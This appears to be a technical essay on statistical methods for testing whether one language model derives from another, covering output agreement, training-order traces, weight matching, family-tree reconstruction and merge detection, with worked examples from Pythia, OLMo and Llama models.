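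Poor controls hurt the test much more than extra prompts do. When the group drew just four controls at random, precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, which mixes general models with specialised ones for areas such as medicine and code. If the suspect and the candidate are both coding models and all four controls are general models, the two coding models will look related. A tester with a single case can choose suitable controls by hand, as the group points out, but she needs to know which similarities to match.

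### The Pythia pair

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained one set of Pythia models on the Pile, a collection of English text, and a second set on a deduplicated Pile, with repeated documents removed. It trained the two 1.4-billion-weight models in separate runs, with the text in different orders, and neither run used the other's weights or outputs.

Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often Pythia 1.4B agreed with each of Bench-A's ten pretrained models, which they used as controls, and with two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia 1.4B.

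| Model compared with Pythia 1.4B | Relationship | Agreement (μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Control with the lowest agreement | 0.4875 |
| All ten controls, on average | Controls | 0.584 |
| Phi-2 | Control with the highest agreement | 0.6453 |
| Fine-tuned on the lamini-docs dataset | Child | 0.7714 |
| Pythia 1.4B deduped | Trained separately on nearly the same data | 0.7976 |
| pythia-1.4b-sft-full | Child | 0.8205 |

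The deduplicated model's share, 0.7976, falls between those of the two real children. Kuditipudi and colleagues report a p-value of 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ against independence. That matches a simpler calculation than the pairwise test, based on the share being 4.4 standard deviations above the average of the ten controls. The pairwise test would also reject independence. If these shares held in a sample of 100 prompts, its p-value against Phi-2, the closest control, would be about 0.008, and all ten comparisons would pass. With 1,000 prompts, the p-value against Phi-2 would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

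The experiment's prompts came from the Pile, which both Pythia models had trained on. Two models probably agree more often on text that both have seen, which favours the counterexample. But the effect also appears with Nikolić and colleagues' own prompts, which did not come from the Pile. On 1,000 of these, Pythia 410M and its deduplicated version agreed 62% of the time, against 33% for an average pair of pretrained models in Bench-B. Only two pairs agreed more often.

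Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this kind of counterexample. They warn that models trained on similar data may behave alike even if neither derives from the other, and that ruling out this explanation may take further analysis. The Pythia pair shows how large the effect can be.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that shared training data, rather than some quirk of the Pythia project, causes the overlap. On their measure, three pairs of standard and deduplicated Pythia models of equal size averaged 0.39, above the 0.33 between DeepSeek's models and their bases. They also compared Pythia models with others trained on the Pile. GPT-NeoX 20B, from a separate EleutherAI project, and RWKV, which has a different kind of architecture, each had an overlap of 0.43 with Pythia. Cerebras-GPT, which a different company trained with a different tokeniser and recipe, reached 0.35. Pairs with no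 documented relationship averaged 0.15 on the same version of the measure. The gap is wide, though each sample has only three to twelve pairs.

### What the rejection is worth

A p-value measures how badly the data fit one explanation. To choose between explanations, the tester needs a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each.

Suppose, for illustration, that agreement between two models averages 0.58 if they have nothing special in common, 0.78 if they were trained separately on the same data, and 0.82 if one derives from the other. The first value roughly matches the controls, and the other two are guesses that put derived models slightly above same-data models. Suppose also that each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, about the spread of the ten controls. Before testing, the tester thinks there is a 90% chance that the models have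 nothing special in common, an 8% chance that they share data, and a 2% chance that one derives from the other. She then observes an agreement of 0.7976.

| Explanation | Typical agreement | Relative likelihood of 0.7976 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special in common | 0.58 | 0.00008 | 90% | Below 0.1% |
| Same data, trained separately | 0.78 | 0.94 | 8% | 81% |
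| One derives from the other | 0.82 | 0.90 | 2% | 19% |

The observation favours derivation over "nothing in common" by about 12,000 to 1, but it is almost neutral between derivation and shared data, at 0.96 to 1. Derivation is much more probable than before the test only because "nothing in common" is now very improbable. Shared data was four times as probable as derivation before the test, and it still is. Even an agreement of 0.85 would favour derivation over shared data by only about 2 to 1.

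So the rejection is almost no help in a dispute where both sides accept that the models share data. If Orrin openly trained on the same public crawl as Larkfield, a p-value of 10⁻⁵ against unrelated controls is evidence only against the claim that their models are unrelated, which Orrin never made.

The same rejection is useful in other circumstances. If Orrin had told customers that it used only its own licensed archives, the result would contradict that claim. If Larkfield had never released its corpus, saying "we trained on the same data" would be an admission that itself needed explaining. Someone screening a public repository may have good reason to expect derivation, because fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than pretraining a new one. With starting probabilities of 30% for derivation and 1% for shared data, an agreement of 0.7976 would make derivation about 97% probable.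 This helps explain how a test can do well on benchmarks full of fine-tuned models and still fail on the Pythia pair.

### How much separately trained models have in common

Training data leaves recognisable marks on what a model writes. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to recognise which of seven large datasets a passage came from. All seven were filtered from the same public web archive, Common Crawl. The model told C4 and FineWeb apart about 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers did so 63% of the time. The distinguishing features were formatting, vocabulary and subject matter. For instance, the software that extracted one dataset's text very often left blank lines between sentences.

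They then used three models, each pretrained on a different one of these datasets, to generate 8,192 passages per model from a single starting token. The classifier, trained only on the original datasets, matched 89.15% of the generated passages to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% for original text. Guessing would have matched 33%. In a further test, the mixture of sources in a model's output roughly matched the mixture in its training data.

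Developers who filter the same web archive differently will therefore leave different marks on their models, while developers who download the same finished dataset will leave similar ones. A tester could use such a classifier to check whether shared data plausibly explains a high score, but not to rule out derivation, because a fine-tuned model may also carry its parent's marks. The method is also less reliable when two datasets contain the same sources in different proportions.

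Accuracy also makes models agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them, because both are usually right. Nikolić and colleagues reduce this problem by avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation. Other researchers look only at questions that both models get wrong.

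But separately trained models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models on HELM, a public leaderboard, gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a four-option question, random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive.

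In the HELM data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of all questions. That is higher than the 97% for two Meta models, one of which appears to be built on the other. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. An undisclosed link is an obvious suspicion, but the agreement rate cannot show what kind of link it would be.

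Models with no shared lineage can also look related when their internal activations are compared. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of seven pretrained models, none derived from another, on 200 questions. REEF, an earlier method for tracing models, treats a similarity below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, but every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Replacing the trained weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, so most of the similarity above REEF's threshold came from training. With REEF's own settings and a correction for a known bias, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5 7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). Alibaba developed both Qwen generations, so they probably share some training data, though Tang and colleagues did not test that explanation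 separately.

### Controls trained on the same data

The natural remedy is to use controls trained on the candidate parent's data. Suppose Larkfield trains its model a second time, with the same recipe and text but new random choices. If Orrin used neither model, Orrin's model is as likely to agree more with the first as with the second, whatever data Orrin trained on.

The repeats then work like the relabelled copies in the exact test. With k of them, the original has a 1 in k + 1 chance of ranking closest to Orrin's model by luck, so nineteen repeats are enough for a false positive rate of 5%. With a single repeat, adding prompts would push that rate towards 50%, because one of Larkfield's two models will almost certainly be slightly closer to Orrin's, and enough prompts will make even a tiny gap statistically significant. Larkfield can measure the agreement between particular models very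 precisely with thousands of prompts, but it needs more training runs to learn how much that agreement varies by chance.

Those runs are expensive. *Pythia* (2023) explains that its developers trained only one copy of each model because 25 random seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing, or roughly $400,000 each. Nineteen repeats would therefore cost $7.6 million, even though the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion weights. An outside tester usually can't make such controls even with enough money, because she lacks the training data.

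Some same-data controls already exist for small models. Van der Wal and colleagues released repeated Pythia runs with up to 410 million weights, which include 225 pairs of models of the same size trained on the same data. A researcher could use these pairs to measure how often Nikolić and colleagues' test wrongly links same-data models, without training new models.

Close controls can also hide real derivation. Suppose a tester adds the deduplicated model to the ten controls and tests whether Pythia 1.4B is related to each of its two fine-tuned children. The lamini-docs child agrees with Pythia 1.4B on 77.1% of prompts, less than the new control's 79.8%. The test is therefore very unlikely to link that child to its parent, and using more prompts makes a link even less likely. The other child's agreement rate is 2.3 percentage points higher than the control's. If these are the true rates,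 the tester needs about 1,600 prompts for a 50% chance of detecting the relationship.

Nikolić and colleagues list controls trained on "very similar data" as a cause of missed derivations. They are right, but without such controls, a test can mistake shared data for descent, as happened with the Pythia pair. When same-data models and heavily fine-tuned children score in the same range, the choice of controls only determines which error the tester makes.

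Better prompts might separate fine-tuned children from models that only share the parent's training data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* found that runs trained on the same data agreed most on common words and function words such as "the" and "of", and diverged on rare words, nouns and verbs. If a fine-tuned child keeps its parent's particular predictions about rare words, it should agree with the parent more than same-data models do on prompts that call for such words. The study included no fine-tuned models, so this remains a conjecture. It also found that the larger models' predictions slowly became more similar again late in training, while the smallest models' did not. If this trend continues beyond the study's largest model, which had 410 million weights, shared data will be an even greater problem for tests of today's much bigger models.

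Choosing prompts on which models tend to disagree doesn't seem to stop the Pythia pair from standing out. To save queries, Nikolić and colleagues also tried drawing 64 candidate prompts at a time and keeping the one that best separated the pretrained models, which cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 with little loss of accuracy. Average agreement between pretrained models fell from 33% to 6%, and agreement between the two Pythia 410M models fell from 62% to 15%. Relative to the average, the Pythia pair's agreement rose from 1.9 times to 2.5 times.

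*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a finer baseline. For each question, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers coincide, so errors that nearly every model makes count for less. This would do little to discount errors that only models trained on the Pile make, unless the comparison group included several of them.

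## The mislabelled Pythia 2.8B: independence from one particular training run

Pythia 1.4B and its deduplicated version, which looked like parent and child in the output-agreement test, were trained on nearly the same text but in different orders. Kuditipudi and colleagues used that difference to build a test of whether a suspect model carries any trace of the order of the candidate parent's training examples. When they tested both models against Pythia 1.4B's training order, Pythia 1.4B had a p-value of 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ and the deduplicated version had a p-value of 0.96.

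The paper calls the developer Alice and the suspect's owner Bob. Alice's transcript α lists training examples and the position of each in her training run. Bob's β is either a model that Alice can query or only a piece of text. Under the training-run null, α ⊥ β, a different shuffle of Alice's data would not have changed Bob's model or text.

### Why the order leaves a trace

Each training step adjusts the weights to fit the current batch, and later steps partly undo the adjustment. Christopher Potts, a co-author of the test, shows this with an experiment on OLMo 2 7B in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026). The model's loss on a newly inserted text (the average negative log-probability per token, so lower means better predicted) fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps. Over the next 175 steps it rose to between 2.50 and 2.55, while the loss on a comparison text stayed near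 2.75.

A model only partly forgets earlier text, so its losses roughly show when it saw each text. In a checkpoint saved at step 80,000, the loss was lowest on examples from step 75,000, then on those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Examples from step 100,000, which the model had not reached, had the highest loss. When the group repeated the measurement on a model that had seen the data in a different order, the differences disappeared. The word "palimpsestic" comes from palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing still shows faintly under the new.

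The earlier *Pythia* paper concluded that training order had little effect on memorisation, because memorised sequences turned up at an even rate throughout the training data. It counted a sequence as memorised only if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. According to Potts, this result discouraged at least one of the test's lead authors. He thinks the strict criterion hid the effect of order, because it treats a sequence the model almost reproduces the same as one it has forgotten. Probabilities also reflect small differences, which matters because the correlation between a sequence's probability and its position in the training data is typically between 0.001 and 0.1.

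### From probabilities to a p-value

Alice takes a random sample of her training examples and records the probability that Bob's model assigns to each one. She computes Spearman's rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in her run. If Bob's model derives from hers, later examples should tend to have higher probabilities.

Some texts are much easier to predict than others, which can hide such a faint trend. Alice can correct for this by taking the log-probability that Bob's model gives each text and subtracting the one given by a reference model that she knows is independent of her shuffle. Here is an invented example with five texts.

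| Position in Alice's run | Text | Bob's model (log-probability per token) | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather report | −2.00 | −1.90 | −0.10 |
| 2 | Poem | −3.40 | −3.35 | −0.05 |
| 3 | Recipe | −2.50 | −2.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Chess notation | −3.90 | −3.95 | +0.05 |
| 5 | Legal notice | −1.70 | −1.80 | +0.10 |

The correlation between position and the probabilities from Bob's model is only 0.1, and nearly half of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation at least that high. The correlation between position and the differences is 1, which only one of the 120 orders gives, so p is about 0.008.

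Real samples are far larger. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.0008, and with a million it gives about 10⁻²³.

The p-value is valid for the same reason as in the permutation test on weights, with shuffled positions in place of shuffled hidden units. Even if Bob trained on all of Alice's documents, that can't favour the ones that happened to come late in her run.

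The argument depends on Alice having shuffled her training data. If she had trained on web pages first and an encyclopaedia last, any model that predicts encyclopaedia text well would seem to show traces of her training order. For models trained in stages, the test therefore works only within a stage whose data the developers shuffled.

The test's power depends heavily on the reference model. When Pythia 6.9B deduped was tested against its own training order with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the standard Pythia 6.9B. Models trained on the same data in another order work best. As long as the reference model is independent of Alice's shuffle, a poor choice only makes her more likely to miss a real derivative, whereas poorly chosen controls led to false accusations in Nikolić and colleagues' test.

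### The label on Pythia 2.8B

The Pythia models trained on the standard Pile went through about 300 billion tokens, nearly one full pass. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the published models against both training data orders, using 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens.

| Published name | p against the standard order | p against the deduplicated order |
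|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.15 |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| pythia-2.8b | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| **pythia-2.8b-deduped** | **1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰** | **0.91** |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 (an earlier release) | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| pythia-12b | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.95 |
| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

Every model except pythia-2.8b-deduped matches its label. That model shows no trace of the deduplicated order and a strong trace of the standard one, so EleutherAI probably trained it on the standard Pile and published it under the wrong name. The p-value of 0.91 for the deduplicated order would normally be weak evidence of independence, but it is stronger here because the same test easily detected that order in the smaller 1.4B model and in the earlier release of the 2.8B model.

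*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post written with help from EleutherAI, tests the label by retraining the model from its published starting weights on each version of the Pile and measuring which result ends up closer to the published checkpoints. The standard Pile came closer on every hardware set-up tried with both versions, but the margins were small, with a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the best run. In a control experiment with the deduplicated 70-million-weight Pythia, whose label nobody doubts, the deduplicated Pile came closer. None of the retrained models matched the originals exactly, and the writer calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". Together with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ from an unrelated method, it leaves little doubt that the 2.8B model is mislabelled.

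The post also reports that some of the published files for the standard model, pythia-2.8b, were copies or near-copies of the deduplicated model's files. EleutherAI was correcting them when the post appeared. The p-values of 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ may therefore come from a single training run, in which case the first does not confirm the second. Anyone who downloaded both models to study the effect of deduplication may have compared two copies of the same model.

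### Fine-tuned models and unrelated ones

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested just over 40 models from Hugging Face, most of which other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Their summary gives a p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six models, but their detailed results contain seven exceptions. Three are OLMo models with p-values between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, which are low enough for practical purposes. The other four come from Pythia 1.4B or its deduplicated version and have p-values of 0.000005, 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64.

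The last three had become much worse at predicting the original training text. Their losses on it were 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for their base models, so on average they gave each correct token a probability 4 to 13 times lower. The group concludes that Bob can escape detection only by badly damaging the model. That seems right for a general-purpose chatbot, but one of the three is called fin-pythia, and a company that wants a model for financial documents may not mind if it has become worse at everything else.

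More training weakens the trace but doesn't necessarily erase it. The group tested the final OLMo 7B model, which had since trained on another 544 billion tokens, against the order of its first pass through the data. The p-value was still below 10⁻¹⁰, though they needed 64 million query tokens. For a later OLMo version, which had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, it was below 10⁻⁴ with 256 million query tokens.

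For models that derive from neither Pythia order, every p-value was above 0.1. These models included Llama 3 8B, four OLMo models and a deduplicated Pythia 6.9B trained with a different seed. The paper's other results provide a larger check, because the group tested most Pythia and OLMo models against the orders of datasets those models had not trained on. Excluding the mislabelled model, two of these 63 tests gave p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about three.

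### When Alice has only Bob's text

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for cases in which Alice can't query Bob's model.

In the method that needs less computation, Alice counts how many short phrases Bob's text shares with each batch of her training data, then correlates the counts with the batches' positions in the training order. This can work because language models sometimes repeat phrases from their training data, and more often from recent batches. The method needs a lot of text. For Pythia 6.9B deduped at step 100,000, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million (roughly ten novels) and 0.002 with 6.4 million. The summary's figure of "several hundred thousand" tokens therefore looks too low. After another 43,000 training steps, the median p-value was 0.29 even with 19 million tokens. Alice might use the method to estimate how much of a social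 network's text comes from her model, but not to identify one account.

The other method needs far less text but more computing. Alice returns to a checkpoint from near the end of her run and repeats the last part of training several times, reshuffling the data each time. If Bob's text came from her model, it should be more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. The group tried this on models with 3 million weights that they had trained on short stories. Repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. But the test lost its power, even with 32,000 tokens, once Bob had fine-tuned his copy on 1% as many documents as Alice's run had used.

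For larger models, the group used the three published versions of OLMo 2's last pretraining stage, which cover the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. They generated text with one version and used the other two as the repeats. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-weight model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-weight one. These p-values are too low. The method scores how far the version that generated the text stands out relative to the spread among the repeats, and two repeats give a very poor estimate of that spread. If a text's log-probability follows a bell curve across such models, scores this high occur by chance more than 10% of the time. The group warns that using only two repeats makes the p-values volatile.

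### A replayed order counts as dependence

The test against Alice's order detects any way her shuffle could have affected Bob's model, not only copying of the trained weights.

According to the *Pythia* paper, EleutherAI trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same data in the same order. Tests on the standard 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models all reject independence from that order, with p-values from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁸⁴. So if Alice's run produced the 12B model, the 1.4B model is dependent on her run. Yet neither model came from the other, and they could not have shared starting weights, because they have different shapes. The rejection is correct, because the same shuffle influenced both models, but it doesn't prove that one descends from the other.

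An outsider could repeat the order just as easily. EleutherAI publishes the data already shuffled, along with a tool that reconstructs every batch, so that other researchers can replay its training. Two companies that download such data and train on it from beginning to end will share an order without using each other's models. This explanation is plausible for a project as open as Pythia, but not for a developer that kept its order private. In that case, rejecting independence means that something from the run leaked, whether the weights, the outputs or the ordered data.

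Changing the order of the training data removes the dependence, even when the data is the same. If Orrin steals Larkfield's training corpus and trains on it in Larkfield's order, the test can detect the theft. But if Orrin reshuffles the corpus first, the training-run null is true even though Orrin stole the data.

Two models can also share starting weights but see their training data in different orders. The standard and deduplicated versions in the early releases of Pythia 2.8B appear to be such a pair. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* compared their weights after 1,000 training steps and found a cosine similarity of 0.993. Separately drawn random weights would have a similarity near zero, so the two models almost certainly started from the same weights. Yet the deduplicated model has a p-value of 0.73 against the standard order, because the data was shuffled independently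 of the starting weights and sharing them therefore gives no evidence of a shared order.

Whether this pair satisfies the null hypothesis depends on what the transcript α includes. Kuditipudi and colleagues first define it as a full record of the run, which would include the starting weights, but then reduce it to the examples and their order because their tests use nothing else. The two models are dependent under the full definition, though the order test can't detect this, and independent under the reduced one. In practice, starting weights and order often change together, as in the repeated Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues. A developer who reuses someone's code, data and seed may therefore copy both.

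The null can also be true for models that share most of their training. The three OLMo 2 versions share about 99% of their pretraining and differ only in the data order of the last stage. Each is independent of the other two's shuffles of that stage, so they can serve as one another's repeats. If Bob had taken Alice's model from just before her last stage, testing against that stage's order would give no evidence that his model derives from hers, and Alice would have to test against the order of an earlier stage.

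### What the test costs

To run the test, Alice needs the ordered training data, which few developers publish. The main experiments rely on Pythia and OLMo, whose developers do publish it. Others may withhold theirs for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. They can still run the test privately, but then everyone else has to trust their result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the relative positions of the Wikipedia articles.

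The disclosed order must also be the one actually used in training. A dishonest developer could rank some documents by the probability the suspect model assigns them, then present that ranking as the order of her own run. The suspect model would appear to show traces of that order, and the p-value would be meaningless. The developer could prevent this by lodging a record of the order with a third party before the suspect model appeared.

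Alice also needs many queries because the effect is so small. The group estimates that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001, and that these would cost $179.20 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. That is cheap, but by their calculation the test would take 56 million separate requests, which a provider could notice or block.

Alice can run the test even if Bob's service returns only text and no probabilities. She gives it the beginning of a training example and checks whether the next token it produces matches the real one. On OLMo 7B, three million such prompts with one sampled answer each gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Four answers per prompt lowered it to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, but sixteen did no better, at 6.4 × 10⁻⁶.

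## The Llama 2 and Mistral families: models fine-tuned from a common base

The three versions of OLMo 2 share about 99% of their pretraining, but none derives from another. Fine-tuning produces the same relationship on a much larger scale. Suppose two companies, Larkfield and Orrin, each download Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Larkfield trains its copy to answer legal questions, and Orrin trains its copy to write adverts. The two models are siblings because neither company has used the other's weights, but a test of the separate-initialisation null gives the same result for them as for a parent and child.

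### Twenty-one models with one architecture

Zhu and colleagues also ran their exact tests on the 21 Llama-style models they used to check their robust test, and again detected every dependent pair. Weight matching and activation matching gave all 69 dependent pairs a p-value of at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while the 141 independent pairs had p-values spread between 0 and 1.

The table shows six of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B. A lower number in the third column means the two models' next-word predictions are more alike.

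| Model | Relationship to Llama 2 7B | Difference in predictions (log scale) | Weight matching (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Child | −10.87 | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| CodeLlama | Child | −10.62 | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llemma | Grandchild, through CodeLlama | −10.24 | ≤ 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama (first version) | Trained separately | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | Trained separately | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Fine-tuned from the first Llama | −10.40 | 0.16 |

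The first Llama's predictions are closer to Llama 2's than those of any of the three descendants in the table. The weights, however, completely separate Llama 2's descendants from the other models. They also show that names are a poor guide to descent, since Vicuna 1.1 and Vicuna 1.5 come from the same project but have different bases.

Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest of these cases because its lineage went through another 750 billion tokens of training after Llama 2, 37.5% as many as Meta used to train Llama 2. Its p-value is still the lowest the test can produce, because further training doesn't move hidden units to other positions.

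The group also tested Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B was again at most 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin 70B, had p-values of 0.571 and 0.539 against Llama 2 70B. Miqu therefore shares weights with Llama 2 70B. The test can't show which model derives from the other, but Llama 2 was public before Miqu appeared.

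In most of the 69 dependent pairs, both models descend from Llama 2. Twelve of the 21 models belong to the Llama 2 family, counting the base, and they form 66 of the 69 pairs. (The paper describes six separate families, but these numbers require at least seven.) Llama 2 is in only 11 of the 66, and both models descend from it in the other 55. Some of those 55 pairs are parent and child, like CodeLlama and Llemma, and the rest are siblings or more distant relatives.

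Zhu and colleagues count any two models in the same family as dependent, which is right under their null hypothesis. Two models fine-tuned from the same base share the randomness of that base's training, so anyone who knows how each was fine-tuned can learn something about one from the other. But if Larkfield accused Orrin of copying its legal model, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ would show only that both companies had started from Llama 2, which neither denies.

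### A null hypothesis that allows for the base

To settle that dispute, a tester needs a null hypothesis that takes the common base as given:

θ₂ ⊥ θ₃ | b

Here b is the base model's weights, θ₂ and θ₃ are the two fine-tuned models, and the vertical bar means "given". If the null hypothesis is true, someone who already has Llama 2 learns nothing more about Orrin's model by studying Larkfield's.

Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, which doesn't work here. With everything else fixed, the base completely determines both fine-tuned models, so the conditional null is true of every pair, even a parent and child. The random choices made during fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples, must therefore count as random too. Larkfield's choices affect its own model and anything built from it, but not Orrin's.

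Relabelling the hidden units can't test this null. Anyone who has the base knows which unit belongs in which position, so a relabelled copy of Larkfield's model is less probable than the original. The training-order test still works because it applies to any stage in which the developer shuffled the data. If Larkfield kept a record of its fine-tuning order, it can test Orrin's model against that order and get a valid p-value, no matter how much of Llama 2 the two models share. But the test may have little power, because a fine-tuning set can contain as few as several thousand examples, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues sampled at least 100,000 sequences in their main experiments.

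Without such a record, the tester can subtract the base from both models and compare the remaining changes. Suppose the base's weights form a vector of magnitude 100, and each round of fine-tuning adds a change of magnitude 10, perpendicular to the base and to every earlier change. The cosine similarity is then 0.990 between two siblings and 0.995 between a parent and child. After the tester subtracts the base, the siblings' similarity is 0 and the parent and child's is 0.71, because the child's change includes all of the parent's.

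While developing modelDNA, their tool for comparing weights, Bin Adil and Aamir found that models fine-tuned from a common base typically have raw similarities of 0.99 or more, while the changes from different training runs are nearly orthogonal (their similarity is near 0).

Two siblings can still have similar changes if their developers fine-tuned them on the same data. The two Pythia models had the same problem. The tester can also subtract the wrong base. Suppose two companies separately fine-tune CodeLlama, and she subtracts Llama 2. Both results then include CodeLlama's own change from Llama 2. If all three changes have length 10, the two models have a similarity of 0.5, although neither came from the other. To avoid this, she has to subtract their nearest common ancestor, which she may not know about.

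### Reconstructing a family tree

With many models from one family, a tester can try to work out all the relationships together. In the example above, each sibling is 10 units from the base but about 14 units from the other siblings, so linking each model to its nearest relatives should connect children to parents and not to siblings.

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen built a method called MoTHer on this idea in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024). They checked it on three image models that they had fine-tuned from one parent, changing only the seed. In all three cases, the siblings were farther from each other than from the parent. This is a demanding check because the siblings shared their fine-tuning data, but three models are a small sample.

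Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two linked models came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where w is a weight in a layer, μ is the layer's mean and E means the average. The method adds up k over the layers. Horwitz and colleagues found that this score rises almost steadily while a model trains on broad, general data and falls while it specialises. Among fine-tuned models, the one with the higher score is therefore the likelier parent. The tester has to know which kind of training took place, because the rule reverses for general training. An algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total distance, with a penalty for links that point the wrong way.

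The method recovered 94% of the links, including their direction, among 105 image models that the group had fully fine-tuned from five separate bases. In a deeper tree of 121 models over five generations, it recovered 79%. On five published versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, it made one mistake, placing version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 when the two are siblings. The method had access to all the weights and still made this error, which is the one that matters most in a dispute over whether two models are siblings.

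Bin Adil and Aamir describe a later project, Model Atlas, that also uses weight distances to reconstruct family trees across whole repositories. They report that neither project solves the problem of undocumented merges and distillation.

A tester who has no weights but can see probabilities can look for inherited training. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities that a model gives to its fine-tuning examples, and a child inherits much of its parent's gain. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses this to find both the links and their direction. For each fine-tuning task, the method measures how much the average log-probability changes between a candidate parent and the model in question. If the candidate is the true parent, only one task should show a gain. The score is

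largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

Suppose training on maths raises the log-probability of maths examples by 0.5, training on translation raises that of translations by 0.3, and training on summaries raises that of summaries by 0.4. The model in question was trained on maths and then on translation.

| Candidate parent | Maths | Translation | Summaries | Score |
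|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model (the true parent) | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Base model | +0.5 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sibling that learned maths, then summaries | 0 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The true parent scores highest. The sibling scores lowest because it has learned something that the model hasn't. Reversing the roles, with the translation model as the candidate parent of the maths model, gives −0.3, and this asymmetry shows which model derives from the other. But the score can fail when one task has a much larger effect than the others. If maths training raised the log-probability by 0.7, the base would score 0.4, higher than the true parent. The experiments did find far larger gains for maths than for other tasks.

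On 25 small trees of seven or nine models, this method found the right parent 74% of the time when the tester had the examples used for fine-tuning, and 56% of the time with new examples from the same datasets. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. The tester must also know all the fine-tuning tasks and have every model in the tree. A company checking a contractor's work might meet these conditions, but someone investigating a rival's model rarely would. When the tester had the models' weights, simply measuring the distance between them found every parent-child link in the same trees, but not which model was the parent.

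### Models with more than one parent

Merging breaks the family tree, because a merged model has two or more parents. Bin Adil and Aamir treat the merged model's weights y as a mixture of the candidates' weights x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with shares that add up to 1. Candidates from one family are so similar that fitting the shares directly gives little more than noise. Because the shares add up to 1, however, the problem can be rewritten in terms of differences:

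y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

If x₀ is the common base, the terms in brackets are the changes from fine-tuning. These changes point in different directions, so the shares β become easy to estimate. Monarch-7B is a merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

The fit produces shares for any model, even one that isn't a merge, so modelDNA also calculates how much of the error left by the best single candidate disappears when it allows a mixture. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge that someone has since fine-tuned scores about 0.4. A model that isn't a merge but is a sibling of one of the candidates scores about 0.25. The tool reports a merge at 0.30 or above.

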